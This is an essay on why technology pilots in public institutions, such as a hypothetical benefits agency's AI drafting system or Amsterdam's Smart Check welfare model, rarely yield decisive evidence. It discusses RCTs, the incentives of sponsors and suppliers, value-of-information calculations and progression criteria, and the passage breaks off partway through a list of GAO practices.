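# Why technology pilots in public institutions rarely yield decisive evidence for adoption

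## What pilots are for and when their evidence is decisive

A pilot is a limited, time-bound use of a technology or policy before a decision on wider use. A ministry might pay a new benefit in eight towns, or a city might run some of its welfare applications through software, and officials then decide whether to extend it to everyone else. Governments run many pilots. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review for the British Cabinet Office, mapped 123 past and planned pilots in nine departments. More recently, Tom Adeyoola, co-author of a Labour review of start-ups, said the British government has "more AI pilots than Heathrow" (quoted in Civil Service World's *If government is serious about digital transformation and AI*).

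A hypothetical benefits agency has 200 offices with 50 caseworkers in each, and it decides a million claims a year, or 5,000 per office. A supplier offers an AI system that reads a claim and drafts a decision for a caseworker to check and sign. The agency could buy the system for all 200 offices, refuse it, or try it in some offices first.

Suppose an agency tries a new system in ten offices, and the average wait for a decision there falls from 30 days to 24. Whether the system caused the drop depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same offices over the same months without it. The wait might have fallen anyway because fewer people made claims that summer. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so evaluators estimate it from people, offices or periods without the technology. When Britain tried out personal advisers for lone parents on benefits in the late 1990s,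 the evaluators attributed only about 20 per cent of the jobs that participants found to the programme, according to Jowell, and estimated that participants would have found the rest anyway. Comparing an office with its own past costs little but is unreliable, because other things may change over the same period. An evaluation of Jobseeker's Allowance used this before-and-after design, and changes in the national economy undermined it.

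A randomised controlled trial (RCT) deals with this by assigning the technology at random. The agency could pick 100 of its offices by lot and give them the system. Busy offices and offices with an enthusiastic manager would then be split roughly evenly between the two groups, and a difference too large to be due to chance would have to come from the system. The agency would also need to know what its caseworkers do today. The British government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises evaluators who compare an AI system with business-as-usual to document precisely what that involves before the system arrives.

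### The 2003 review of British pilots

Jowell's review grew out of an official report of 2000 that called for "more and better use of pilots". A panel of ten officials and academics began work in September 2001. Its staff sent a questionnaire to eleven chief social researchers across the UK administrations, two of whom replied that their departments ran no pilots. The staff also read the literature, compiled case studies and held 31 interviews: 15 with government analysts, ten with policy officials, three with people from area-based programmes and three with ministers.

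Jowell separated impact pilots, which measure a policy's effects against a counterfactual, from process pilots, which work out how to deliver the policy. In the review's definition, "pilot" should mean a rigorous early evaluation before national roll-out, while the policy is "still open to adjustment in the light of the evidence compiled".

The review found that some of what departments called piloting was not piloting, though it gave no number. *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) reports this finding as "many pilots aren't pilots!", but the review says "some". Usually, ministers had already settled both the policy and how to deliver it. A manifesto had promised it, or Parliament had passed it after so many compromises that nobody wanted to reopen the text. Philip Davies, who worked on the review, later told a seminar at the London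 School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine that ministers would often announce a pilot and its national roll-out at the same time (LSHTM, *Policy Pilots and Evaluation*, 2013). Conversely, departments gave genuine trials names such as "pathfinder" and "trailblazer", which suggested success in advance, and one minister reported having been offered a choice of labels.

This testimony comes from insiders, most of whom had run pilots and liked them, so it explains how a pilot becomes uninformative but not how often that happens. It is also more than twenty years old. Practice has changed since then, though less than one might expect. In its evaluation strategy for 2026 to 2030, the Cabinet Office (2026) describes itself as "beginning to make it a routine part" of policy work.

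### Four purposes and one study

Jowell's remedy was largely to state a pilot's purpose in advance and to reserve the word "pilot" for genuine ones. But Ettelt and colleagues suggest that officials often wanted something other than evidence of effectiveness. They studied three programmes that the Department of Health in England launched in the mid-2000s, using 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. All three had independent academic evaluations and two had RCTs, so these were among the more rigorous pilots.

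They found four purposes for pilots. Piloting for experimentation tests whether a policy works, and it assumes that the answer is really uncertain. Piloting for early implementation is the first stage of a national roll-out. In piloting for demonstration, capable sites show everyone else how to implement the policy, "like the expert chef doing a cooking demonstration". Piloting for learning is for policies whose practical details nobody has worked out yet.

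Suppose the benefits agency wants a pilot to serve all four purposes and has money to equip 40 of its 200 offices. For an experiment, it should choose the 40 at random, keep a comparison group without the system, and leave the software unchanged until the trial ends. If the 40 are the start of a roll-out, holding other offices back is just a delay. A demonstration calls for the best-managed offices, whose results are a poor guide to the other 160. And if caseworkers are still learning how to use the drafts, the agency will want to change the screens and checking rules every fortnight, so no single version will be used on enough cases to evaluate it. A bigger evaluation budget does not help, because the conflict is over which offices take part and whether the system may change.

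The Whole System Demonstrators ran into most of these problems. The programme tested telehealth (remote monitoring of symptoms such as high blood pressure) and telecare (safety alerts for people who receive social care) at three sites, and its RCT covered more than 6,000 people. Local managers had applied to show off what they could already do, but the trial's rules prevented them from enrolling their existing users. *Policy experiments* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) reports that some people involved complained that the protocol also stopped sites from correcting procedures they knew to be unsuitable. Meanwhile, the Department was paying for a network that encouraged the rest of the health service to consider buying the devices being tested.

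In the Partnerships for Older People Projects, 29 local partnerships set up more than 600 projects to keep older people well and out of hospital. This was a sensible way to collect ideas, but the Department changed the purpose of the evaluation after choosing its evaluators, asking them to measure whether the programme as a whole was effective. By then it was too late to select control groups, so the evaluators had to construct a comparison from a national household survey. Even a perfect comparison would have produced an average over hundreds of different projects, which would probably have been of little use to a minister.

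Vagueness about a pilot's purpose has some advantages. Ettelt and colleagues point out that a programme with several aims can unite people who would disagree over a single one, and that local managers may join a pilot more readily if it is not called an "experiment". But vagueness also makes it harder to judge later whether the policy worked.

It is better to pursue the purposes one after another. HM Treasury's *Test and Learn* (2026), guidance for British departments, separates exploratory testing from the final evaluation. Teams first change the intervention freely, recording each change, and run an RCT or a similar study once it has settled. The prison and probation service followed this sequence for Building Choices, its programme for people who have offended, with early tests of screening tools and delivery before a planned RCT. On this view, learning is a legitimate purpose for a pilot.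 Love (2026), in *10 things we learned running rapid AI experiments*, reasonably uses more than a dozen experiments at Britain's Department for Business and Trade to draw lessons about working methods. *Prime Minister's AI Exemplars*, a page on the British government's flagship AI projects, combines learning with demonstration in its plan to learn from a first rollout and pass the lessons on to the other projects. A counterfactual is necessary for deciding whether to equip a whole agency, but not for learning or demonstration.

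### Decisive evidence

Evidence from a study is decisive if at least one plausible result would have changed the decision. A pilot that confirms everyone's expectations may still be decisive, provided that a bad result would have stopped the roll-out. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a study's result instead of deciding now. This value is zero if no result could change the decision.

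The benefits agency could miss this standard by signing a contract for all 200 offices before the pilot ends. Even if the decision is still open, it could miss the standard by running too small a pilot. Suppose caseworkers get 5 per cent of claims wrong today and the agency would refuse a system that raised this to 6 per cent. A pilot of 400 claims will contain about 20 wrong decisions if the system makes no difference and about 24 if it is unacceptable. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about four either way (the standard deviation is √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4), so a count of 24 would not tell the agency whether the system is acceptable. The pilot would clearly reveal a doubling of errors, but if nobody considers a doubling plausible, no plausible result could change the agency's decision.

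Adoption is a separate matter from decisiveness, and real cases exist for every combination.

| | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisive** | Education Maintenance Allowance: England tried several versions of a payment to keep teenagers in education, and the results shaped the national scheme | Smart Check: Amsterdam tried a model for screening welfare applications and dropped it after poor results |
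| **Not decisive** | Individual Budgets: a minister announced the national policy while the trial was still running | Earnings Top-Up: a change of government ended plans for a wage supplement, whatever the pilot areas had shown |

The Education Maintenance Allowance pilot is only a partial example of decisive evidence. The government had more or less committed itself to an allowance of this kind, but its likely effect and its form were still undecided. The pilot tested the form by comparing payment to the student with payment to the parent, and payment to the student did better.

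Individual Budgets gave people who needed social care a sum of money to buy their own services. Thirteen local authorities took part, and an RCT compared more than 1,300 people with and without a budget. In October 2006, less than a year into the programme, the new care minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that individual budgets would become national policy. The trial continued, but the main decision it could have informed had already been made. When the evaluators presented draft findings that put the budgets' cost-effectiveness below what officials had expected, somebody in the room answered, "I just refuse to believe it". Ettelt and colleagues record the officials' defence that experience at the sites already looked promising. A former civil servant at the 2013 seminar similarly said that people inside a department know whether a pilot is working before the report comes. They do learn something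 from the sites, but their impressions have no counterfactual, and in this case they were too optimistic about cost.

The telehealth trial was sound and could have informed the decision on adoption, but the government did not wait for its full results. Both the Department and the Treasury had asked for evidence on cost-effectiveness. Before any was published, the Department released headline figures without the researchers' caveats, and the Prime Minister, David Cameron, called the trial "a huge success" and promised to take the technology nationwide. A 2012 paper in the *British Medical Journal* then reported fewer deaths and hospital admissions, but a second paper there a year later found that adding telehealth to patients' usual care was not cost-effective.

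The two failures are distinct if we go by the decision as officials described it and ask whether it was still open when results were due. The telehealth decision was, though only narrowly, since individual health service organisations still had to choose whether to invest. If we go instead by what officials privately intended, the two failures are probably the same, because no result would have changed the decision of officials who were always going to ignore bad news. Ettelt and colleagues argue that the Department used both trials to confirm a direction it had already chosen. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Individual Budgets needed a minister who would wait for the results, but no improvement to the telehealth trial would have made anyone heed its cost result.

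The table cannot show that second failure. It would group telehealth with the Education Maintenance Allowance, because both had decisive pilots and both went ahead. For the same reason, the number of pilots that lead to adoption is a poor measure of whether anyone used the evidence.

A low adoption rate is not in itself a failure. If the benefits agency tries ten AI tools and only three are any good, it should adopt three. Jowell recommended that governments count a pilot that exposes a flawed policy as a success, because it may have averted a larger and more expensive embarrassment. Civil Service World uses "pilotitis" for projects that start and stop without lasting change, and *Scaling Mission-Oriented Pilot Projects* (Abou Hamdan, Dinckol and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in knowledge about how successful pilots grow beyond a small scale. Both complaints are reasonable when the technology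 works.

Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot is a very clear example. The system scored welfare applicants on 15 characteristics to pick out applications for investigation. In internal tests it had been 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, and the city had corrected an early bias against people with non-Western nationalities. In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through it to test whether it treated applicants without bias and detected problems better than caseworkers did. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that it failed on both counts. It flagged more people instead of fewer, was no better at finding the applications that deserved scrutiny, and now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. In November the responsible city official stopped the pilot. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*,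 the system's entry in the Dutch government's register, lists it as "out of use".

The pilot's evidence was incomplete, and accounts of how it was run conflict. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model. But according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no side-by-side comparison. Lighthouse Reports also thinks a higher score threshold would easily have fixed the excess of flags, though not the new bias, and the project's manager wanted another 12 months. The pilot was therefore decisive about the model Amsterdam had, but much less so about whether a better one was possible. Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be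 biased against women and Dutch nationals.

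## How the incentives of sponsors, suppliers and evaluators shape a pilot

Most of the people who gain from a clear answer about a technology have no say in the pilot. If a pilot shows that a benefits agency's AI system causes wrongful refusals, claimants avoid the refusals and taxpayers save the licence fees. But the agency head who championed the system looks foolish, the pilot team loses its project, and the supplier loses a contract. When people make ordinary choices about timing, staff and money with their own interests in mind, that is enough for such a pilot to end up short, small or unpublished, even if nobody is dishonest.

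### Ministers, agency heads and their staff

In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell explained why public officials avoid honest evaluation. Politicians present each reform as though it were certain to succeed, but large improvements are hard to achieve with the means governments usually provide, so the results are likely to disappoint. An official who has promised success has a lot to lose from a clear measurement, and will prefer an evaluation whose outcome they can control.

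He called these officials "trapped administrators" and offered them some ironic advice. They could ask participants for testimonials, because people are polite about help they have received. They could compare people who finished a training course with people who dropped out, which favours the course because determined people are more likely to finish. They could launch a reform after an exceptionally bad year, because the next year will probably be better anyway.

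Governor Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut, presumably without meaning to, timed a crackdown on speeding in a way that made it look more effective than it was. He began it after a record number of road deaths in 1955. Deaths then fell from 324 to 284, and he credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell looked at a longer run of years and found that deaths had often swung by similar amounts. The most striking change was the rise just before the crackdown, and that rise had probably prompted the crackdown. Campbell thought the policy did some good, but that part of the drop would have happened without it. The benefits agency could easily repeat the mistake by installing its AI system just after a record backlog.

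Managers further down also have reason to worry, because data collected to judge a programme can show how efficient and honest its administrators are. If the agency records the error rate in every pilot office, those rates will also rank the office managers, and some of them may find ways to spoil the data. Campbell therefore wanted evaluators to judge policies and never individual administrators.

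Career incentives also influence pilot staff. According to an essay in Boston Review, people at the World Bank, education ministries and USAID, the American government's aid agency, are rewarded for getting programmes up and running. For a long time the main indicators of performance were the number of projects launched and the amount of money spent, and by that measure a pilot succeeds as soon as it starts. Local staff may also work unusually hard during a pilot, as officials in China have done, which makes the technology look more effective than it would be in routine use.

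Campbell proposed that politicians commit themselves to solving a problem instead of to a particular solution. The head of the benefits agency could say that claims take too long, that the agency will try AI drafts first, and that it will try a shorter claim form if the drafts do not help. The agency could then respond to a bad result by trying the form, without the head suffering a personal defeat. Campbell also suggested letting the usual lobbying decide which areas were eligible for a pilot and then drawing lots between matched pairs. The proposals are sensible, but he gave no evidence that politicians who adopt them survive a failed pilot. Participants in the 2013 LSHTM seminar said that people in Britain often see a U-turn as weak leadership rather than learning.

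Other testimony from that seminar fits Campbell's account. Ministers who announced a national roll-out together with the pilot had trapped themselves from the start. One researcher recalled that the department had settled the policy at its highest level before the evaluators finished their report, although the order of events later made it look as if the pilot had shaped the policy. Philip Davies described a different motive in his "long grass theory of pilots", in which a minister who wants to be rid of a problem orders a slow pilot to postpone it. Ministers already committed to a policy want a quick pilot, but they too have little use for decisive evidence.

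All this evidence is anecdotal, and the participants disagreed about who was to blame. One suggested that in earlier years most opposition to evaluation had come from civil servants, who might have pretended it came from ministers.

### Suppliers and other advocates

The administrators Campbell described fear an evaluation that goes badly. In *It pays to be ignorant* (2002), the economist Lant Pritchett asked why so few public programmes are rigorously evaluated. His model centres on advocates, whom he treats as the public sector's equivalent of entrepreneurs. He argued that advocates invest too little in finding out what works because a credible estimate of their programme's effect may make it harder to raise money for it.

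A blog post, *This is the fourth summary and commentary on the essays* (2009), lays out the model's premises. Advocates are rational and want as much funding as possible for their programme. They have to win over three groups:

- core supporters, who need little persuading because they are altruistic or have a stake in the programme, such as a contract to deliver it;
- the general public, who pay for the programme and want more assurance that it works;
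- hard-headed economists, who expect large effects and accept only randomised trials as proof.

An advocate has a limited budget and a rough idea of how well the programme works. She can spend the money on a rigorous trial, or she can "pilot and promote", which means running a small pilot and advertising its results.

The model predicts that advocates gain from a trial only if their programme is very effective, like vaccination or PROGRESA, Mexico's cash payments to poor families. The benefits of most other programmes are harder to detect in a trial, and publicity raises more support for them. A less altruistic public demands a larger effect before it will pay, so fewer programmes can pass the test. The model also predicts that advocates will keep quiet about each other's bad results. Each could gain by leaking a rival's results but would suffer for it later, so they all say that aid is good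 and the world needs more of it.

A simpler version of this calculation applies to the benefits agency's supplier. Suppose the supplier would make a profit of £20 million from equipping all 200 offices. It thinks that a demonstration in ten keen offices, plus good publicity, would give it a 60 per cent chance of a sale, for an expected profit of £12 million. An RCT would cost the supplier £1 million, and the agency would buy the system after a good result and refuse it after a bad one. The supplier then prefers the trial only if it puts the chance of a good result above 65 per cent (0.65 × £20 million − £1 million = £12 million). If the agency never bought anything without a trial, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent. The supplier's willingness to run a trial therefore depends on how readily the agency buys without one, even when the product and the supplier's honesty stay the same.

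A supplier that avoids a trial may not lose the agency's trust. Pritchett's economists would infer that the supplier expects a poor result and trust its product less, but his general public would not, and a busy procurement team might not either. Many suppliers also have little idea how well their product works in a benefits office, so their reluctance is only weak evidence against it.

A more serious weakness is that Pritchett bases his premise about what advocates want on his dozen years at the World Bank, not on data. The shortage of evaluations he tried to explain is also probably less severe now. Olofsgård (2012), in *The Politics of Aid Effectiveness*, reported that RCTs were becoming the World Bank's dominant tool for impact evaluation and that some philanthropic funders would no longer pay for projects that an RCT could not evaluate. The Hewlett Foundation, an American grant-maker,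 lists Pritchett's paper in a post as one of several that led to a movement for more evaluation through collective action. This growth in evaluation is roughly what the model would predict once funders start to demand proof.

A supplier can also offer its software free for the length of a pilot. This appeals to an agency with no budget for experiments, but it distorts what the agency learns. The cost figures omit the licence fee, and the supplier's engineers may fix problems that the agency would later have to pay someone to fix. After a year, the caseworkers are used to the system, so removing it is expensive. The agency should therefore cost the pilot at the full price it would pay for 200 offices, and record any help that the supplier would not give to all of them.

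### Donors and NGOs

NGOs depend on donors, who rarely see the results of what they pay for. Niehaus reports in *Theory of Good Intentions* that only 3 per cent of donors even claim to have done research comparing the effectiveness of alternatives. Economists usually explain this by the cost of research, which may not be worth the trouble for a small gift and produces information that every other donor can use for free. An NGO whose donors do not ask for a trial has little reason to pay for one.

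Olofsgård points out that the people who receive foreign aid cannot vote in the country that gives it, while voters there know very little about how the money is spent. A minister who has to defend the aid budget therefore needs success stories, which favours results that are quick, visible and clearly due to the donor. This is a poor basis for a pilot, because a two-year grant rewards whatever changes within two years. A donor who wants the credit also has more reason to launch something new than to pay for the fifth year of somebody else's project. Donors also tend to set up their own project offices outside the recipient's government, which often draw skilled staff away from it. A pilot run by such an office may succeed without showing whether a health ministry could run the same technology.

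Donors and NGOs had set up many small mobile-phone projects in Uganda's health system, often with overlapping aims and software that could not exchange data. In January 2012 the Ministry of Health ordered a halt to electronic and mobile-health projects that it had not cleared. It then began to coordinate projects centrally, and a national eHealth policy followed in 2016. The halt was a reasonable response to duplication. But ministry approval does not give a pilot a way to estimate what would have happened without the technology, so even a well-coordinated pilot can leave it unclear whether the technology improves health.

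Large institutions have not been much better at learning from their projects. The Center for Global Development's *Rescuing the World Bank* (2006) judged the Bank to be as poor as virtually all other development institutions at generating knowledge about what works. Olofsgård shows how trying to fix this by making donors insist on better evaluation could backfire.

In his model, a government rewards an aid agency for immediate results, because those are all it can measure. The agency can improve these results by choosing better projects, or by spending less on learning, such as training local staff, and more on operations. RCTs measure immediate results more accurately, which lets the government attach stronger rewards to them. Better measurement helps a patient government, which keeps the rewards moderate to protect learning. Under an impatient government, which does not moderate them, the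 agency chooses better projects but neglects learning even more. If that neglect does more harm than the better projects do good, the RCTs make aid less effective.

This is a theoretical possibility, and Olofsgård does not estimate how often it happens, but it could plausibly happen in the benefits agency. If the agency measured waiting times precisely and rewarded offices for cutting them, managers would have a strong reason to push the AI drafts through quickly, and much less reason to make sure that new caseworkers can still judge a claim without a draft.

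### What 233 British pilots show

Evaluators have mixed interests too. They usually want longer studies with more data, and a clear answer makes for a better publication. But they often work under contract to the department whose policy they are judging, and they may want another contract. In 2011 the British minister Eric Pickles told a parliamentary committee that "you can probably get an academic to do anything you want". Participants in the LSHTM seminar said that some departments had become less tolerant of bad news in the 2000s, which could put pressure on evaluators.

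Are government pilots rigged, then? Vaganay (2014), in *Evidence-based policy or policy-based evidence?*, tested this on a dataset of 233 pilots that British departments launched between May 1997 and May 2010. They covered employment and welfare, education and parenting, and crime and justice. He reasoned that a government committed to a policy would be tempted to give it a shorter pilot, to hold the pilot in better-performing places, and to report the results selectively. He measured commitment in three ways:

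- whether the government called the pilot a "pathfinder", which signalled that it meant to roll the policy out;
- whether the policy came from the governing party's last manifesto;
- how senior the person who announced it was, on a six-point scale that ran from no apparent announcement up to the prime minister.

Commitment was associated with significantly shorter pilots but had no significant effect on the choice of sites or the reporting of outcomes. Vaganay concluded that there was "little overt evidence of crude bias" and that sponsorship bias seemed more limited than in industry-funded clinical trials.

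These results are not equally reliable. The finding on length draws on about 200 pilots. The test of site selection covers only employment programmes, for which Vaganay checked whether high-performing Jobcentre districts were more likely to host a pilot. The test of reporting is a close reading of six reports, far too few to rule out a moderate bias. The pilots were also not designed mainly to be representative, whether or not the government was committed to the policy, so the sites could mislead even if nobody had chosen them to make the policy look good.

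I would expect deliberate rigging to leave another trace as well.

 

Departments cut short only 11 of the 233 pilots (just under 5 per cent) and extended 25. Few sponsors, then, could have secured a good result by stopping a pilot as soon as the early figures looked favourable, which is a known problem in drug trials.

Short pilots seem to result more from impatience than from an attempt to rig the results. Most policies take time to work, so a short pilot is not a reliable way to get a favourable result. Researchers interviewed for Jowell's review described one or two pilots that wrongly predicted failure because they ended too early. Ministers interviewed for the same review complained about "the evaluation tail wagging the policy dog", and worried that a pilot gives some deprived areas benefits that others have to wait for.

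Such impatience can be reasonable. Suppose the AI system does cut the wait for a decision by six days, and 160 of the agency's 200 offices still lack it. Each extra month of piloting then makes about 67,000 claimants wait six days longer than they need to.

The difference in length has other possible explanations. Policies in a manifesto may be easier to test, although Vaganay controlled for the type of evaluation and the department. Ministers may also use some pilots to postpone a problem. Those pilots would probably be long and uncommitted, which would make the committed ones look short by comparison.

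A short pilot limits what anyone can learn, whatever the motive for keeping it short. Planned lengths ranged from two months to four years and averaged 20 months. If the benefits agency ran its pilot for six months and appeals took nine, it would learn a lot about waiting times but almost nothing about wrongful refusals. The agency head could then report a success without hiding any data.

Vaganay's evidence weakens the charge that governments commonly rig their pilots, but it supports Campbell's broader point that commitment hinders learning. It cannot test Pritchett's main prediction, because the dataset omits policies that went national without a pilot. It also offers little reassurance about supplier-funded evaluations. Vaganay studied departments that paid for research on their own policies, and the medical research he cites found more spin in studies whose sponsors had a vested interest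 in the treatment. A software company with a contract at stake probably resembles a drug manufacturer more than a government department.

### Separate evaluators, registration and publication

Hiring a separate evaluator is the usual remedy and it helps, but British experience suggests that it is not enough. Individual Budgets and the telehealth trial both had separate evaluators, and officials did not wait for the full results of either. Outside evaluators can also come under pressure. Vaganay cites a survey by the LSE GV314 Group in which evaluators reported that policy-makers sometimes pressed them about their findings, though he cautions that the respondents may have wanted to look good.

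Who controls the evaluator's money matters more. The benefits agency should pay for the evaluation from a budget that neither the pilot team nor the supplier controls, and the fee should not depend on the result. If the supplier contributes, it should pay into that budget and have no say over the design or the report. According to AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, Campbell later proposed that rival groups of evaluators criticise and cross-check one another's work, and that communities test an idea for themselves when considering whether to adopt it. The agency could arrange a cross-check fairly cheaply by giving a second team the same data.

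Public registration means publishing the plan before the pilot starts, including its dates, offices, main outcomes and intended analysis. The evidence for registration here is indirect and comes mostly from the trouble Vaganay had without it. No procedure or protocol fixed how long a British pilot should last. He could not find a precise start or end date for more than a tenth of the pilots, even after searching policy documents and the press. Without a planned end date, nobody outside the department can tell whether a pilot stopped early. Registration would not have forced committed ministers to run longer pilots, but it would have let critics object while there was still time to change the plan.

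Guaranteed publication makes it harder for a sponsor to delay unwelcome results. Departments sometimes embargo reports, and Vaganay cites the argument that control over accepting and releasing reports is the client's main means of influencing their content. A contract can remove much of that control by letting the evaluators publish their findings on a fixed date, whatever the results. The same date should apply to headline figures, so that a department cannot release them early, as happened with the telehealth trial.

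However, guaranteeing publication gives an advocate who expects a mediocre result even more reason to avoid a trial. By Pritchett's logic, the guarantee works only if advocates also lose something by avoiding a trial. The benefits agency can ensure this by refusing to buy the system for all 200 offices until it has trial results. Olofsgård's model suggests that the agency should then choose carefully what the trial measures. If it counts only waiting times, the supplier and the managers will focus on those, so the trial also has to last long enough to count the appeals.

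## Writing down the decision before the pilot starts

A benefits agency that refuses to buy an AI system until it has trial results still has to decide which results would be good enough. If it hasn't decided, and the pilot finds that waits fell by four days while wrong decisions rose from 5 to 5.5 per cent, the agency head could call the pilot a success while the caseworkers' union calls it a failure, and they could not settle the disagreement from the data. The agency can avoid this by writing down, before the system handles its first claim, who will decide, between which options, by what date, on which measure and at what threshold.

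The person who decides needs the power and the budget to act on the result. The Innovation Team at US Customs and Border Protection, which tries out technologies for border officers, had started 73 pilots by July 2022. Under its own guidance, the team was supposed to find a "transition partner" before investing, a part of the agency that would fully deploy the technology if it proved useful. But 19 of the 39 completed pilots did not move into use, according to HSToday, a news site on homeland security. The agency may have been right to drop some of those technologies. Still, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that consistent written agreements with partners would lower the risk of piloting something that no part of the agency wanted to take over.

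The list of options affects what the pilot has to measure. Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials*, use the example of free school uniforms. Uniforms are very unlikely to reduce attendance, so a trial that only tests whether they help may seem pointless. It is much less obvious whether they are better value than cash payments, and a comparison found that uniforms in Kenya were more cost-effective at adding years of schooling than an unconditional cash transfer in Malawi. If the benefits agency's real alternative to AI drafts is a shorter claim form, the agency also needs to know what the form would achieve.

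The date of the decision should determine when the pilot's results are due, since results often arrive too late to influence policy. Jacobzone and colleagues add that late evaluations, if positive, tend to be used to validate a choice already made. The US Department of Veterans Affairs ran a five-year pilot that trained veterans for high-tech jobs, and Congress legislated for a successor in January 2025, before GAO had published its final assessment. If the benefits agency settles its budget each October and appeals take nine months, the pilot's last claim must be decided by the previous December.

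A vague measure lets almost any result count as success. When the US Department of Defense piloted contracts for employee-owned companies, officials told GAO that one priority was to expand the defence industrial base. They set no measurable objective, and any new contract would have expanded the base a little.

### What a pilot is worth

The threshold is harder to choose, and the value of information helps here. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the calculation in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). For each possible result, multiply the probability of the result by the value of the best option after seeing it. Add these up, then subtract the value of the best option now:

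Value of information = Σ [P(result) × value of best option after that result] − value of best option now

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency gains £10 million from adopting the AI system if it works and loses £6 million if it doesn't. The agency estimates a 0.6 chance that it works. Refusing the system is worth nothing. Adopting it without a pilot has an expected value of 0.6 × £10m − 0.4 × £6m = £3.6m, so the agency should adopt it if it can learn nothing more.

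Pilot A comes out positive for 80 per cent of systems that work and 30 per cent of systems that do not.

1. The probability of a positive result is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60.
2. After a positive result, the chance that the system works is 0.48 ÷ 0.60 = 0.8. Adoption is worth 0.8 × £10m − 0.2 × £6m = £6.8m, so the agency adopts.
3. The probability of a negative result is 0.40, and the chance that the system works is then 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 0.3. Adoption is worth 0.3 × £10m − 0.7 × £6m = −£1.2m, so the agency refuses and gets nothing.
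4. Deciding after the pilot is worth 0.60 × £6.8m + 0.40 × £0 = £4.08m. Subtracting £3.6m leaves £0.48m, which is the value of the pilot.

Pilot B takes place in offices where enthusiastic staff make a poor system look good. It comes out positive for 80 per cent of systems that work and 60 per cent of those that do not. A positive result has a probability of 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.72 and raises the chance that the system works to 0.67, which makes adoption worth about £4.67m. A negative result has a probability of 0.28 and lowers the chance to 0.43, but adoption is still worth about £0.86m. The agency would adopt after either result, so the expected value is 0.72 × £4.67m + 0.28 × £0.86m, the same £3.6m as before, and Pilot B is worth nothing.

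The agency should be indifferent between adopting and refusing when the chance that the system works is 0.375, because 0.375 × £10m = 0.625 × £6m. A result can change the decision only if it moves the agency's estimate across that threshold. Pilot A's negative result does this, but Pilot B's does not. Because the threshold depends on the £10 million and the £6 million, a conventional test of statistical significance, which ignores both amounts, could set it much too high or too low.

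Pilot A is worth running only if it costs less than £480,000, including the cost of delay. If the gain and the loss would both build up evenly over five years, a six-month wait removes a tenth of each. Deciding after the pilot is then worth 0.9 × £4.08 million ≈ £3.67 million, and the advantage over adopting at once shrinks to about £72,000, before evaluation costs. A more accurate pilot can make up for the delay. One that came out positive for 90 per cent of working systems and 10 per cent of those that don't work would be worth £1.56 million without the delay and about £1.04 million with it.

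All these figures rest on guesses, and the guessed probability that the system works is the easiest to bias. If the agency raised that probability from 0.6 to 0.7, it would adopt the system even after a negative result from Pilot A, so the pilot would be worth nothing. People who are sure of a programme will therefore see little point in testing it, and they can be badly wrong. Several American states funded Scared Straight, which sent young offenders to prison for a day to frighten them out of crime. It had celebrity backers and a film. Jacobzone and colleagues cite a review of seven randomised trials, which found that the teenagers who took part were more likely to offend later.

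The estimate of the loss can also be wrong. If the agency counted only its own money, left out the harm to wrongly refused claimants and put the loss at £2 million, Pilot A would again appear worthless. The agency should ask people with no stake in the project to estimate both numbers, and check whether the pilot is still worth running across the range of their answers.

### Stop, amend or go

Medical researchers often set thresholds for a pilot in advance, called progression criteria. A medical pilot usually tests whether a larger trial is feasible, so the criteria mostly concern whether enough patients join, follow the treatment and stay in contact. In a common scheme, the project stops if the results fall in the red zone, goes back for changes if they fall in the amber zone, and proceeds if they fall in the green zone.

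Choi, Beattie and colleagues published a clear example in 2009. They wanted to know whether four Canadian hospitals could support a large trial of epidural pain relief for patients having major surgery. They set targets beforehand:

- each hospital would recruit one patient a week;
- at least 70 per cent of eligible patients would join;
- no more than 5 per cent would switch to the other treatment;
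- the researchers would follow at least 95 per cent to the end.

Each hospital recruited half a patient a week, and only 23 per cent of eligible patients joined. More than a quarter of the epidural group switched. The only target they met was for follow-up, which reached 97 per cent. The researchers concluded that a large trial might not be a feasible way to study the question. Without the targets, they could easily have described 112 recruits and excellent follow-up as a promising start.

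In 2016, Eldridge, Chan and colleagues published an extension of CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, to cover pilot trials. Under the extension, researchers should report any criteria they set in advance for deciding whether, or how, to proceed to the main trial. Pilots usually have too few participants to show whether a treatment works, so the extension recommends estimates with confidence intervals, which show how uncertain the estimates are, rather than formal tests of effectiveness.

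The benefits agency's pilot of 400 claims was too small to tell an acceptable error rate from an unacceptable one, but it could still show whether a proper trial would work. Suitable criteria, again with invented numbers, might be these:

| Measure | Stop | Amend | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers who regularly open the drafts | Under 50% | 50–69% | 70% or more |
| Claims that the agency can link to any later appeal | Under 80% | 80–94% | 95% or more |

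The middle column also helps when a pilot misses a strict threshold by chance, which the CONSORT extension cautions can happen. Suppose 75 per cent of all caseworkers would open the drafts. Even a random sample of 50 would fall short of 70 per cent about one time in six. The agency would then abandon a usable system if it had set a single pass mark, whereas an amber zone would lead it to look for the cause and try again.

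### The GAO's five practices

Public bodies have their own standard for planning pilots. In GAO's *DATA Act* (2016), the auditors drew five leading practices from their earlier work and the academic literature:

1. Set clear and measurable objectives.
2. Describe the method of assessment, including which data to collect, from where and when.
3. Choose criteria for judging whether the lessons would hold in a wider setting, and whether, how and when to extend the pilot.
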